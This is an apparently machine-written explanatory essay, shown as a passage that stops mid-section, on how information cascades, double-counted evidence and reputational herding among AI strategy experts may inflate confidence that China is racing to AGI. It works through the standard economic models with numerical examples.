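# Group polarization and information cascades among AI strategy experts

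## What polarization, cascades and herding are, and what is claimed about China

Group polarization and information cascades are two ways that people who talk to or watch one another can come to agree more firmly than their evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied polarization since the 1960s, and economists have modelled cascades since the 1990s. Both bear on a current dispute in AI policy. Governments take advice on AI from specialists who often read and cite one another, and many of these specialists hold that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary, which matters to the dispute.

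Suppose a senator preparing for a vote on chip exports asks ten advisers whether China is racing to AGI, and all ten say yes. If each has looked into it separately, for example by reading Chinese budget documents, talking to engineers in Hangzhou or tracking chip shipments, she has ten pieces of evidence and can be fairly sure. If all ten took the view from one widely read essay, she has one piece of evidence, which is only as good as the essay. She can't tell from their answers which is the case. Asking how sure they are won't help much, since someone who has heard a claim from nine colleagues may well be surer of it than someone who has spent a month on the documents.

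The scene is invented, but it closely resembles conversations the journalist Derek Thompson has often had with clever people around the AI industry. They tell him they are not experts on China, then defend American strategy by what China will do. According to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), they reason that America cannot slow down unless China does, that China won't, and that America therefore can't. The claim that China won't slow down is a factual one, and people who say they aren't experts on China presumably got it from somebody else.

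### Five terms, and groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term "groupthink" for what goes wrong in close-knit groups when members want unanimity so much that they keep their doubts to themselves and stop looking at alternatives. Researchers also use five narrower terms, and most of what these describe can happen without a close-knit group.

Group polarization is the tendency of a group's members to come out of a discussion with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. For example, parents who each think a school is slightly too lax about phones might meet to discuss it and leave wanting a ban. This differs from groupthink, in which members fail to voice their doubts. A group can polarize even when members voice all their doubts, because when most of them lean one way, most of their arguments will too.

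An information cascade is a sequence in which people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own information, so later choices add no evidence. Suppose the first two drivers approaching a motorway exit turn off because each has heard of a jam ahead. The third driver has heard that the road is clear, but that is one report against two, so she turns off as well. The hundredth driver sees that all ninety-nine cars before him have turned off, but their choices reflect only the first two drivers' information. A cascade differs from groupthink in that the drivers aren't seeking harmony and haven't even met.

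Reputational herding means agreeing with others because being wrong alone damages a person's reputation more than being wrong together. For example, a football pundit who privately expects the underdog to win predicts a win for the favourite, because if the favourite loses, every other pundit will have been wrong too. This differs from groupthink in that the pundit is protecting his career in front of outsiders rather than the unity of the group.

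In an availability cascade, repeating a claim makes it seem more plausible and makes doubting it more likely to draw disapproval, so more people repeat it. For example, after two break-ins, a neighbourhood chat fills with talk of burglary until it is the first thing anyone there thinks of, and when one resident asks for the police figures, her neighbours think she is callous. An availability cascade can spread through the whole public and the press, whereas groupthink occurs in a small group that makes decisions together.

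Correlation neglect is the error of treating reports that share a source as independent pieces of evidence. For example, a newcomer books a dentist because three colleagues recommend him, unaware that all three heard of him from the dentist's brother. Unlike groupthink, correlation neglect can also occur in someone reading several newspapers alone.

Several of these can affect the same person. An adviser may take a view from an essay, hear it from colleagues who read the same essay, and count them as independent sources. He may then leave a workshop more confident in the view, and later keep his doubts to himself for fear of looking naive. It matters which of these is happening because the remedies differ. A secret ballot may reveal his doubts, but it doesn't correct for everyone having relied on the same essay.

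### Who the experts are and how they talk

AI strategy experts are people in laboratories, think tanks, universities, government and online forums who advise or write on how states should handle advanced AI. This loose category includes company heads, former diplomats and people who wrote widely read forum posts. Only some of these experts read Chinese or study China for a living.

Many AI strategy experts have worked in the same places. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the news outlet Transformer, describes two such groups. Citing WIRED, it traces the American chip export controls of October 2022 to several people whose careers overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and the White House science office. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, funded that think tank, RAND (another research organisation that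 advises government), and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Under President Trump, a different group took over, with ties to the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Peter Thiel and to the company Scale AI.

The article's author has a side in the dispute, having co-written a paper critical of the race narrative. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is also Transformer's main funder. The same organization therefore funds some of the institutions that shaped the policy and one of its critics, which is a reason not to infer people's opinions from their donors. Sharing an employer or funder gives people the chance to influence one another, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a belief as a result.

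The channels are mostly public. Experts post on forums such as LessWrong, write newsletters such as ChinaTalk, publish think-tank reports, record podcasts and argue on social media. They meet at the Munich Security Conference, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and in unofficial "Track II" dialogues. Ideas pass between these channels, and readers may not recognize an idea when it reappears. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Transformer notes that he credited the strategy to a RAND draft, so a reader who found it in both places would have seen the same proposal twice.

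The same happens among those who doubt the race, where three sources draw on one person, Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution. Transformer quotes his view that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption. The same words appear in the summary of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, and Chan is one of the two guests on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026).

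### Two claims in one sentence

"China is racing" can mean two different things. The weak race claim is that Chinese firms and the Chinese state compete with the United States for leadership in AI. The strong race claim is that the Chinese state is in an all-out effort to reach AGI first in order to gain lasting dominance. One can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one. Some versions of the strong claim replace AGI with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls such a version "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him with approval. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a critic who calls the race narrative a fiction, but who says only of its "stronger forms" that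 people promote them almost exclusively in the West.

Evidence for the weak claim is easy to find. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests, even though the United States has roughly sixteen times the computing power. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers want to close the gap on AI that improves itself. When American executives called for a slower pace in late 2026, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, answered that "development is paramount", according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

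The strong claim also requires that the Chinese state itself is moving as fast as it can to build AGI, and that it is doing so to gain lasting dominance. None of the three items establishes this. Test scores measure what Chinese models can do, not what anyone in Beijing intends. Chow's developers are companies, not the state. Gao's remark comes closest, since he advises the state, but a government that simply wanted a prosperous AI industry would also refuse to slow down. An observation that is about equally likely whether the strong claim is true or false gives no reason to believe the claim.

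This gap recurs throughout a debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic. The Believer points to a $47 billion round of state investment in semiconductors, and the Skeptic replies that ordinary economic or military reasons would justify it. The Believer notes that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, spoke of developing AGI in 2023. The Skeptic answers that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is much less ambitious. The two agree on the facts but disagree about what those facts are evidence of. ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, mainly on government policy, but warned that the situation could change.

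Readers also confuse the claims because they misjudge China's strengths. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, writes that observers mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole landscape. One of her examples is electricity. China generates about twice as much of it as the United States, and people infer that China will win the AI race, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that spare power cannot make up for the advanced chips China lacks. Even if it could, that would show only that China might win, not whether its government is making an all-out attempt at AGI.

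American officials add to the confusion by using "race" for different contests. According to Transformer, the Biden administration worried that whoever reached AGI first would hold a decisive advantage. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, traces that worry to an earlier and more general concern about the misuse of advanced AI. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI, and his colleague David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Both administrations spoke of a race with China. Policy advice can also be mistaken for a claim about China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites a congressional commission's call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which a person could support as a precaution without a firm view of what Beijing is doing. The senator could therefore hear ten votes for the strong claim even if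 four of her ten advisers meant the weak claim, three meant the strong one, and three meant that America should hurry.

Some positions fall in between. Chan says on the Brookings podcast that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously and want it throughout the economy, but AGI is not their overriding goal. His fellow guest R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agrees that "race" is an oversimplification. But he thinks racing is more "baked into the dynamic" in China than in the United States, where he sees it more as a way to justify policies after the fact. His view is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans invented the race.

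### When belief outruns evidence

Beliefs outrun evidence when they change more than new, independent information justifies. Testing for this requires knowing what people believed at the start, what they then learned, how much of that was independent of what they had already taken into account, and how far their beliefs moved.

A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the senator starts by giving the strong claim a one in five chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an adviser who has studied the matter is twice as likely to say "yes" if the claim is true as if it is false. One "yes" then doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or a one in three chance. Ten independent "yes" answers double the odds ten times, multiplying them by 1,024 to give 256 to 1, or a chance above 99 per cent. But if all ten advisers are repeating a single study, the chance is still only one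 in three, and a senator who treats their answers as independent will be far too confident.

She would like to count independent impressions, meaning what each adviser would believe from their own look at the evidence, before giving weight to others' opinions. Advisers seldom report those and instead say what they think all things considered, including what respected colleagues think. This is often sensible for the adviser, since colleagues know things, but it makes the answers much less useful to somebody adding them up.

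The test concerns how far belief moved, so a belief can fail it and still be true. China may turn out to be racing to AGI even though many who said so in 2024 had little evidence. Overconfidence still matters because officials act on it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that leaders who falsely believe they are in an arms race could take risks that make catastrophe more likely, and adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past. Leaders could also wrongly believe that there is no race, and past overestimates don't settle which mistake is more likely now.

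So the doubters have to pass the same test. Rendall and two colleagues think it far from clear that a race is under way. In support they cite, among others, ChinaTalk's staged debate, the Cairo Review essay and *Against racing to AGI*, which two of them wrote. To argue that Americans built the race narrative, they rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article. Someone who reads all five pieces and counts five separate sceptical sources has counted some people twice. The sceptics may well be right all the same, and ChinaTalk at least argues from Chinese budgets and speeches that others can check.

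Sceptics can also err in the other direction, by failing to respond to new evidence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), published on LessWrong, reports that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI might threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". This is weak evidence of a race, since the article might express only the journal's own view, and warning about a technology is not the same as planning to build it first. But it is evidence against the claim that nobody influential in China thinks about such systems, and sceptics who believed that claim should now be less confident in it.

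A plausible alternative to social influence is the common-evidence explanation, that experts converge because they saw the same good evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones, and claimed it had cost $6 million to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. 80,000 Hours recalls that "everyone was saying" China had caught up. People could easily have reached that view from the model and the share price, without influencing one another. But a cascade would have looked much the same from outside, because it too could have started with a striking event and a memorable label (the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment) and led a great many people to say the same thing within days. 80,000 Hours judges that they were half right, which is consistent with either a sound reaction to early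 evidence or a crowd that overreacted.

Agreement alone therefore cannot decide between the two explanations, because both predict it. If social influence explains the agreement, opinion should depend on who spoke first and who talks to whom, people should say different things in private and in public, and confidence should rise after conversations in which nobody learned anything new. If the evidence explains it, people who never meet should reach similar views after reading the same documents, and should drop those views when the documents turn out to be wrong. Qian observes that talk of China catching up persisted through a year in which evaluations consistently showed Chinese models behind. This somewhat favours social influence, or at least counts against evidence, as the explanation. She attributes the persistence to anxiety about losing. But the people she has in mind also cite talent,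 electricity and data, and each may be weighing those factors independently and honestly, but badly.

Even if the common-evidence explanation is correct and the advisers are not at fault, the senator still can't count their opinions as independent evidence. If ten competent people draw the same conclusion from the same Chinese planning document, she has good reason to think they read it correctly, but their agreement still rests on one document.

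## Models of cascades and of evidence counted twice

Economists have two main accounts of how a whole group can end up relying on very little evidence. In cascade models, people reason correctly but see only what others chose, not their reasons. In models of correlation neglect, people hear a lot about one another's views but misjudge where those views came from. Either process can produce a unanimous group, but people in a cascade should be much less confident than people who neglect correlation.

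### How two endorsements start a cascade

The standard cascade model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). People choose one after another between two options, which are equally likely at the start to be the better one. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that is right with probability p, where p is more than a half. The signals are independent of one another, given which option is better. Each person sees all the earlier choices but none of the signals behind them. People want only to choose the better option and gain nothing by agreeing with others. Anyone who finds the two options equally likely to be better flips a coin.

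Suppose the people are analysts who decide in turn whether to endorse the strong race claim, and let p be 0.7. A favourable signal is then about 2.3 (0.7/0.3) times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 2.3. An unfavourable signal divides those odds by the same factor.

Ann goes first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. If it is favourable, she endorses the claim, and everyone after her can work out what her signal was.

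Bob can infer from Ann's endorsement that her signal was favourable. If his own signal is also favourable, he endorses. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and he flips a coin.

Suppose Bob endorses, so Carol sees two endorsements. She knows what Ann's signal was but can't be certain of Bob's, since he may have flipped a coin. If the claim is true, Bob had an 85 per cent chance of endorsing after Ann did (70 per cent from a favourable signal, plus half of the remaining 30). If it is false, he had a 65 per cent chance. His endorsement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3, whereas a favourable signal would multiply them by 2.3. Together with Ann's 2.3, that gives odds of about 3.1 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance that the claim is true. If Carol's own signal is unfavourable, she divides by 2.3 and gets 1.3 to 1, or 57 per cent, so she still endorses. She is in a cascade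 because she would endorse whatever her signal.

Dan can work out that Carol would have endorsed either way, so he learns nothing from her endorsement and faces the same odds of 3.1 to 1 that she did. He endorses too, and so does everybody after him. The hundredth analyst sees ninety-nine endorsements, but they contain only Ann's signal and a hint about Bob's.

If Bob had rejected the claim after Ann endorsed it, Carol would have known that their signals differed and would have relied on her own, as Ann did. So each pair of analysts either agrees, which starts a cascade, or disagrees, which leaves the next pair in the same position as the first. With p at 0.7, a pair disagrees only 21 per cent of the time, and the chance that ten people decide without starting a cascade is about 1 in 2,500. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that this chance stays below 1 in 1,000 even when the signals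 are almost worthless.

### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose the claim is true. The first two analysts both reject it with probability (1−p)(2−p)/2, which is 19.5 per cent at p = 0.7. They both endorse it with probability p(1+p)/2, or 59.5 per cent. Otherwise they split and the process starts again, so only the ratio of these two numbers matters in the end. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is

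(1−p)(2−p) / (2(1−p+p²)),

which is 24.7 per cent. An analyst who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so watching the others helps her only slightly. But if eleven analysts wrote down their signals separately and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 8 per cent of the time.

The 25 per cent figure depends partly on the assumption that people flip a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021, final version 2024), a review of thirty years of this theory, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues assume instead that people follow their own signal in such cases. Bob's choice then always reveals his signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to (1−p)²/(p²+(1−p)²), or about 16 per cent.

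| Chance one signal is right | Wrong if alone | Wrong cascade, coin flip | Wrong cascade, own signal when tied | Wrong majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 31% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% |

More people would soon make the majority nearly infallible. They wouldn't help the cascade at all, since the later ones add nothing to it.

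Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same conclusion, which he illustrates with a hundred people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Their shared prior information favours restaurant A by 51 per cent to 49. Ninety-nine of them also have private signals that B is better, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal and the first person's choice cancel out, so she follows the prior information and picks A as well. Her choice reveals nothing about her signal, so the third person is in the same position, and all hundred eat at A. If the second person had followed her own signal and gone to B, the third would have learned what that signal was, and everyone else would have gone to B too.

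Banerjee calls this harm to those further back a herd externality. Going to A is the best the second diner can do for herself, but by following the first diner she keeps her own information from ninety-eight other people. In his formal model there are infinitely many options, only one of them yields a return, and some people have no signal. There is some chance that nobody finds the right option, however large the population. People who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

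In the analysts' case, much of the damage comes from having to say yes or no. With an unfavourable signal Carol is 57 per cent confident, and with a favourable one she would be 88 per cent confident, but her endorsement looks the same in both cases. If the analysts published exact probabilities instead, readers could infer each private signal. No cascade would form, and later analysts would come very close to the truth.

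AI strategy experts often publish their reasons, and some publish probabilities, so the model fits them less well than it fits diners. It fits best where the public act is crude, such as signing an open letter or calling something a race. Talking doesn't necessarily prevent wrong cascades. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people seldom pass on all their reasons, especially reasons they got from someone else, and that wrong cascades can still form when people learn only some of the earlier signals. If asking takes even a little time, people eventually do better to copy without asking.

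### What breaks a cascade

After a hundred endorsements the odds on the claim are still only 3.1 to 1, so modest contrary evidence can end the cascade. Suppose a leaked Chinese budget document counts against the claim and is as reliable as one analyst's private signal. The odds fall to 1.3 to 1. The next analyst with an unfavourable signal now puts the claim at 36 per cent and rejects it. Analysts are using their own evidence again, so others can learn from their choices. Even public news that is right just over 57 per cent of the time would be enough to have this effect.

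In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how much public signals help a line of a thousand people whose private signals are right 75 per cent of the time. Without public signals, people end up in the correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. An average of one public signal along the way raises that to 86 per cent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 per cent. They cite a New Mexico village of 84 maize growers as a possible real case. In 1945, none of them grew a new hybrid that yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1947, 60 per cent did. By 1949, only 3 per cent did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

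Public news can do harm if it arrives before anyone has chosen. Suppose that, before Ann speaks, the government releases an assessment slightly more reliable than any single analyst's signal. Ann follows it regardless of her own signal, and so does everyone else. The whole profession is now wrong almost 30 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent, because it relies on the assessment alone. Without the assessment, it would have used slightly more information than one analyst's signal contains.

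A cascade can also end because people suspect that the world has changed. Bikhchandani and colleagues suppose that, after a cascade of a hundred people, there is a one in ten chance that the right answer is redrawn at random. Half of the redraws would give the same answer, so the chance of a real change is 5 per cent. But the possibility is enough to make the next person follow her own signal, and the chance that the group switches is more than 9 per cent. Analysts of a government whose aims might shift could therefore reverse their view nearly twice as often as those aims change.

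Someone with better information can also break a cascade if she judges the claim late in the sequence. An analyst whose signal is right 90 per cent of the time would reject the claim if her signal was unfavourable, however many colleagues had endorsed it. Later analysts may not know how good her information is, but they can infer that someone who disagrees with so many predecessors probably has strong evidence.

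An expert who is only slightly better informed than her colleagues can make the group less accurate if she goes first. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's signal is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. Bob now defers to Ann when their signals conflict, instead of flipping a coin, so his choice reveals nothing about his own signal. Everyone after him follows Ann too, and the group is wrong 29 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suspect that the best-informed people naturally go first, since they have the least to gain from waiting to see what others do. To guard against this, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some modern courts do something similar.

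People who don't look at what others are doing also help. Researchers call them sacrificial lambs, because they give up the benefit of others' knowledge and so make more mistakes, but each of their choices gives everyone else new evidence. Overconfident people can help in the same way, because they trust their own signals too much. An analyst who spends a year studying Chinese sources without reading AI forums may be more useful to her colleagues even if she is no more accurate than they are.

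The last way out of a wrong cascade depends on how strong a private signal can be. In the model above, no signal is right more than 70 per cent of the time. Economists call signals bounded if no signal alone can bring a person's belief closer than some fixed distance to certainty, and unbounded if signals of any strength, in either direction, occasionally turn up. In 2000 Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved that, when people choose in turn between two options and see all earlier choices, the group is sure to learn the truth eventually if signals are unbounded, but can settle on the wrong answer if they are bounded. With unbounded signals, someone eventually gets evidence strong enough to outweigh the earlier choices, however many people have made the same mistake.

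"Eventually" can be a very long time, since overwhelming evidence may be extremely rare. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no data could distinguish a world where such signals almost never occur from one where they never do. In their view, learning stops completely only under particular assumptions. In most versions of the model, though, the group learns more slowly than it could, because people choose for their own benefit and not to inform those who choose later. For claims about what China's leaders intend, an unbounded signal would be something like a set of authentic Politburo minutes. Few analysts will ever see those, and anyone who does may not be free to say so.

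### One report, heard five times

The people in these models know who could have copied whom. Dan ignores Carol's endorsement because he has worked out that she would have given it regardless of her own evidence. Real people often don't know who copied whom, or don't think about it.

Suppose an analyst gives the strong race claim a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A colleague then tells her about a report that was three times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, and she correctly raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. Four more colleagues tell her about the same report, and she treats each mention as new evidence. Her estimate rises to 69 per cent, then 87, 95 and finally 98. She has multiplied her original odds by three five times, or by 243 in all, while each of her colleagues may be at a sensible 43 per cent.

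Suppose each colleague also checked something separately, and each finding was 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The report and each of the five small checks should then count once, which gives 65 per cent rather than 43. She can't work this out if her colleagues say only "I think so too", because she has to know what each of them added.

The same error can also make her too sceptical. Suppose the report was three times as likely to appear if the claim was false as if it was true. Counting it once would lower her estimate from 20 per cent to 8. Counting it five times would lower it to about 0.1 per cent, and she would think anyone who still took the claim seriously was a crank.

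DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, built a theory of group opinion on this mistake, which they call persuasion bias. In their model, a person's influence depends on their connections as well as their accuracy, because others hear a well-connected person's view repeatedly by different routes. People's opinions on many separate issues also tend to line up along a single dimension. If that happens among AI strategists, knowing someone's view on chip exports might let you guess their view on Beijing's intentions, though the two questions are logically separate.

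In 2009, Edward Glaeser and Cass Sunstein described "credulous Bayesians", who update their beliefs by the right formula but don't adjust enough for common sources, unrepresentative groups and speakers who want approval. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models voters who each get a report from the same biased newspaper, plus some independent information. The voters then share their information on social media without accounting for the overlap.

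In 2010 Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin worked out what happens when everyone in a line makes this mistake, each thinking that everyone ahead of them spoke only from private information. Suppose Ann and her colleagues reason this way but state exact probabilities, which would have prevented a cascade. One unit of evidence is one signal, which multiplies or divides the odds by 2.3. Suppose also that the claim is false, and that Ann and Bob happen to get signals in its favour while everyone after them gets a signal against it.

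Ann's signal favours a false claim, and she announces one unit of evidence for it. Bob's signal also favours it, so he adds one unit to Ann's and announces two. Carol treats Ann's one and Bob's two as separate evidence, subtracts one because her own signal is against the claim, and announces two, which makes her 84 per cent sure of it. Dan's signal is also against the claim, but he adds one, two and two, subtracts one, and announces four, or 97 per cent. Eve does the same with her own opposing signal and announces eight, or 99.9 per cent. Three of the five signals were against the claim, and counting each signal once would give it a probability of 30 per cent.

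The overcounting grows with each person. In the tenth person's belief, Ann's single signal counts 256 times, as much as the other nine people's signals put together. Adding people doesn't correct the error, and neither does candour, since everyone stated their belief exactly.

Counting shared evidence only once can lead to conclusions that look perverse. Suppose Bob and Carol have each read Ann's essay and each added some evidence of their own, and a reader sees what all three believe. Bob's and Carol's beliefs both include Ann's evidence, so to count it once, the reader should add the evidence behind those two beliefs and then subtract Ann's. If Bob's and Carol's beliefs stay the same, the more convinced Ann is, the less convinced the reader should be, because more of what the other two believe must have come from her. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a network result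 of this kind, in which rational people partly go against somebody they observe. Hardly anyone reasons this way about their colleagues, and few know enough about who has read what to try.

People can also correct too much for copying. Aislinn Bohren (2016) studied a model in which some people watch others and some don't, and nobody can tell which are which. If people's guess about the share of watchers is roughly right, those who watch eventually learn the truth. If they greatly underestimate it, they mistake copying for independent judgement and can become certain of the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, they dismiss real evidence as copying, and their beliefs swing back and forth forever. A sceptic who attributes every endorsement of the race claim to herding would be making this last mistake.

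### Averaging, and a hub with half the influence

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of people who exchange views repeatedly, rather than speaking once in a fixed order. Each person starts with a belief, expressed as a number. In each round, everyone replaces their belief with a weighted average of the group's current beliefs, including their own. Each person's weights are fixed, add up to one, and represent how much that person listens to each member of the group. If everyone is connected, directly or through others, and keeps some weight on their own view, the beliefs settle on a single number.

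That number is a weighted average of the beliefs people started with, and the weight on each person's belief is their influence. Each listener adds to a person's influence by an amount equal to the listener's own influence multiplied by the weight they give that person, so people are more influential when influential people listen to them.

Imagine a thousand analysts and one very prominent strategist, the hub. Each analyst gives the hub half their weight and keeps the other half. The hub gives half to itself and spreads the rest equally over the thousand. Call the hub's influence h. The analysts' influence adds up to 1−h. The hub receives half of its own influence and half of theirs, so

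h = h/2 + (1−h)/2 = 1/2.

The hub has half of the total influence whether there are ten analysts or a million. If the hub starts at 80 per cent on the strong race claim and every analyst starts at 20, they all end up at 50. If everyone had equal influence, they would end up just above 20.

Independent errors normally cancel out in a big group, but this group loses nearly all of that advantage. If everyone's starting belief is off by a random amount of the same typical size, the final consensus of the 1,001 people is about as accurate as the average of four independent people. Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson proved more generally in 2010 that averaging in a large enough network brings beliefs as close to the truth as you like, provided that no one is too prominent. If someone is too prominent, that person's error stays large in the total and averaging doesn't correct it.

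This problem can also affect fully rational people, not just those who average mechanically. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues covers models in which fully rational people act repeatedly and watch their neighbours. In a "royal family" network, everyone watches a small group who don't watch everyone back, and misleading signals among the royals can lead the whole population to the wrong answer. In more egalitarian networks, where people watch only a limited number of others and the watched also learn from their watchers, the population reaches the right answer.

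DeGroot's model cannot explain how a group becomes more extreme than any of its members were at the start, because an average never exceeds the most extreme belief that went into it. A hub at 80 per cent can pull a group towards 80 but not past it. Reaching 98 per cent takes double counting. Averaging and double counting can easily occur together, though. An analyst who has drifted to the hub's view may notice that all her colleagues now hold it too, and take that as further evidence.

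### Fragile and overconfident agreement

A cascade and a group that double counts evidence can look the same from outside, with everyone endorsing the same claim. They differ in how confident their members are. In the cascade where p is 0.7, an outsider who sees only the endorsements should be 75 per cent confident. An analyst inside it is 57 or 88 per cent confident, depending on her own signal. These figures stay the same whether there are three endorsements or three thousand. In the double-counting group, confidence rises with each endorsement, and Eve is 99.9 per cent confident after only four others have spoken.

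The two groups should also react differently to contrary evidence. One contrary report can end a cascade of any length, because everyone in it knows how little information it is based on. People who have counted the same evidence many times barely change their views after one such report, and the longer they have agreed, the less they change them.

Confidence that rises as more people repeat a claim without adding anything is a better sign of double counting than high confidence alone. If private signals were right 95 per cent of the time, even a rational cascade would justifiably leave an outside observer 97 per cent sure. Another test is to tell the group that its sources overlap. People in a rational cascade have already allowed for that and shouldn't change their minds, but the analyst who heard one report five times should drop from 98 per cent confidence to 43 per cent. Researchers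 can run both tests in a laboratory, but AI strategists rarely publish their confidence before and after a conversation.

Qian observed that talk of China catching up outlasted a year of contrary evaluations, which serves as a rough version of the bad-news test. A rational cascade would probably not have survived that year, since each evaluation was surely at least as informative as one analyst's private hunch. Overconfident agreement could easily have survived it, but so could honest views based on things the evaluations didn't measure, or agreement that people kept up in public to protect their standing.

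## Models and studies of experts who protect their reputations

An adviser who worries about her reputation may state a view she doesn't hold, which her listeners then treat as evidence. Analysts in a cascade, and those who count evidence twice, still say what they believe. John Maynard Keynes described the pressure on such advisers in 1936, in a passage that Marketplace (2008) reprints. He wrote that the long-term investor looks eccentric and rash to average opinion. If he succeeds, people only become surer that he is rash, and if he fails in the short run, he "will not receive much mercy". Economists have since modeled experts in this position. In some models, experts copy one another, and in others they exaggerate their differences.

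### Why it is safer to be wrong together

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who care about their reputations may mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. The argument assumes that able managers see parts of the same truth, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, even when it later proves wrong. Less able managers each see different noise. Observers are therefore more likely to suspect a manager of incompetence when he makes a mistake that another manager avoided than when both make it, because a shared mistake suggests that something misled even able people.

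Suppose a senator asks two advisers, Ruth and Sam, whether a rival country's AI programme will match the best American model by the end of the year. Before they see any evidence, yes and no are equally likely. Half of all advisers are able, but nobody, including the advisers, knows which half. An able adviser's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, and a less able adviser's is right 50 per cent of the time. If Ruth and Sam are both able, their evidence always agrees. Otherwise, their errors are independent. Apart from the numbers, this is the simplified version of the model in Moreno de Barreda (2011), *Reputational Herding*.

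Ruth speaks first and says yes, as her evidence suggests. Sam's evidence says no. At the end of the year everyone learns the answer, and the senator works out how likely it is that Sam is able. If she assumes that both advisers reported their evidence honestly, she reaches these figures:

| | Sam turns out right | Sam turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sam agreed with Ruth | 65% | 46% |
| Sam disagreed with Ruth | 53% | 13% |

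Sam's evidence and Ruth's cancel out, so he thinks yes and no are equally likely. If he agrees with her, he can expect the senator to put the chance that he is able at about 56 per cent on average, compared with 33 per cent if he disagrees. So he says yes, and the senator hears two endorsements that reflect only Ruth's evidence. Bob faced the same tie in the cascade model but flipped a coin, so his answer conveyed some of his information.

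The senator may realize that Sam would have agreed with Ruth whatever he had found. She then learns nothing about his ability from his agreement, and still puts the chance that he is able at 50 per cent. If he disagrees and she takes his dissent as sincere, he can expect her to put it at 33 per cent. Agreeing is still better for him, so he doesn't become more candid when she understands what he is doing.

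Scharfstein and Stein thought that this copying required able people to make the same mistakes. If able advisers' errors were independent, the senator would care only whether Sam was right, and Sam would gain nothing by copying in a tie. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this holds only because the two answers start exactly equally likely. If yes instead starts at 60 per cent, it is still at 60 after Ruth's evidence and Sam's cancel, and Sam does better to say yes even if all errors are independent (his expected reputation is 48 per cent, against 42 for saying no). In a long enough line of such advisers, copying is certain to start, whatever the initial odds.

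In this version Sam is hardly lying, since he endorses the answer he thinks more likely. But suppose the senator should pay for a crash programme only if yes is at least 80 per cent likely. If she had seen the evidence herself, she would have found one piece for and one against, and would not have funded the programme. Instead, she hears two advisers say yes. She also can't tell from their answers whether Sam was protecting his reputation or sincerely following Ruth, because with simple yes-or-no evidence both motives can lead to the same choice.

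### Why experts sometimes exaggerate

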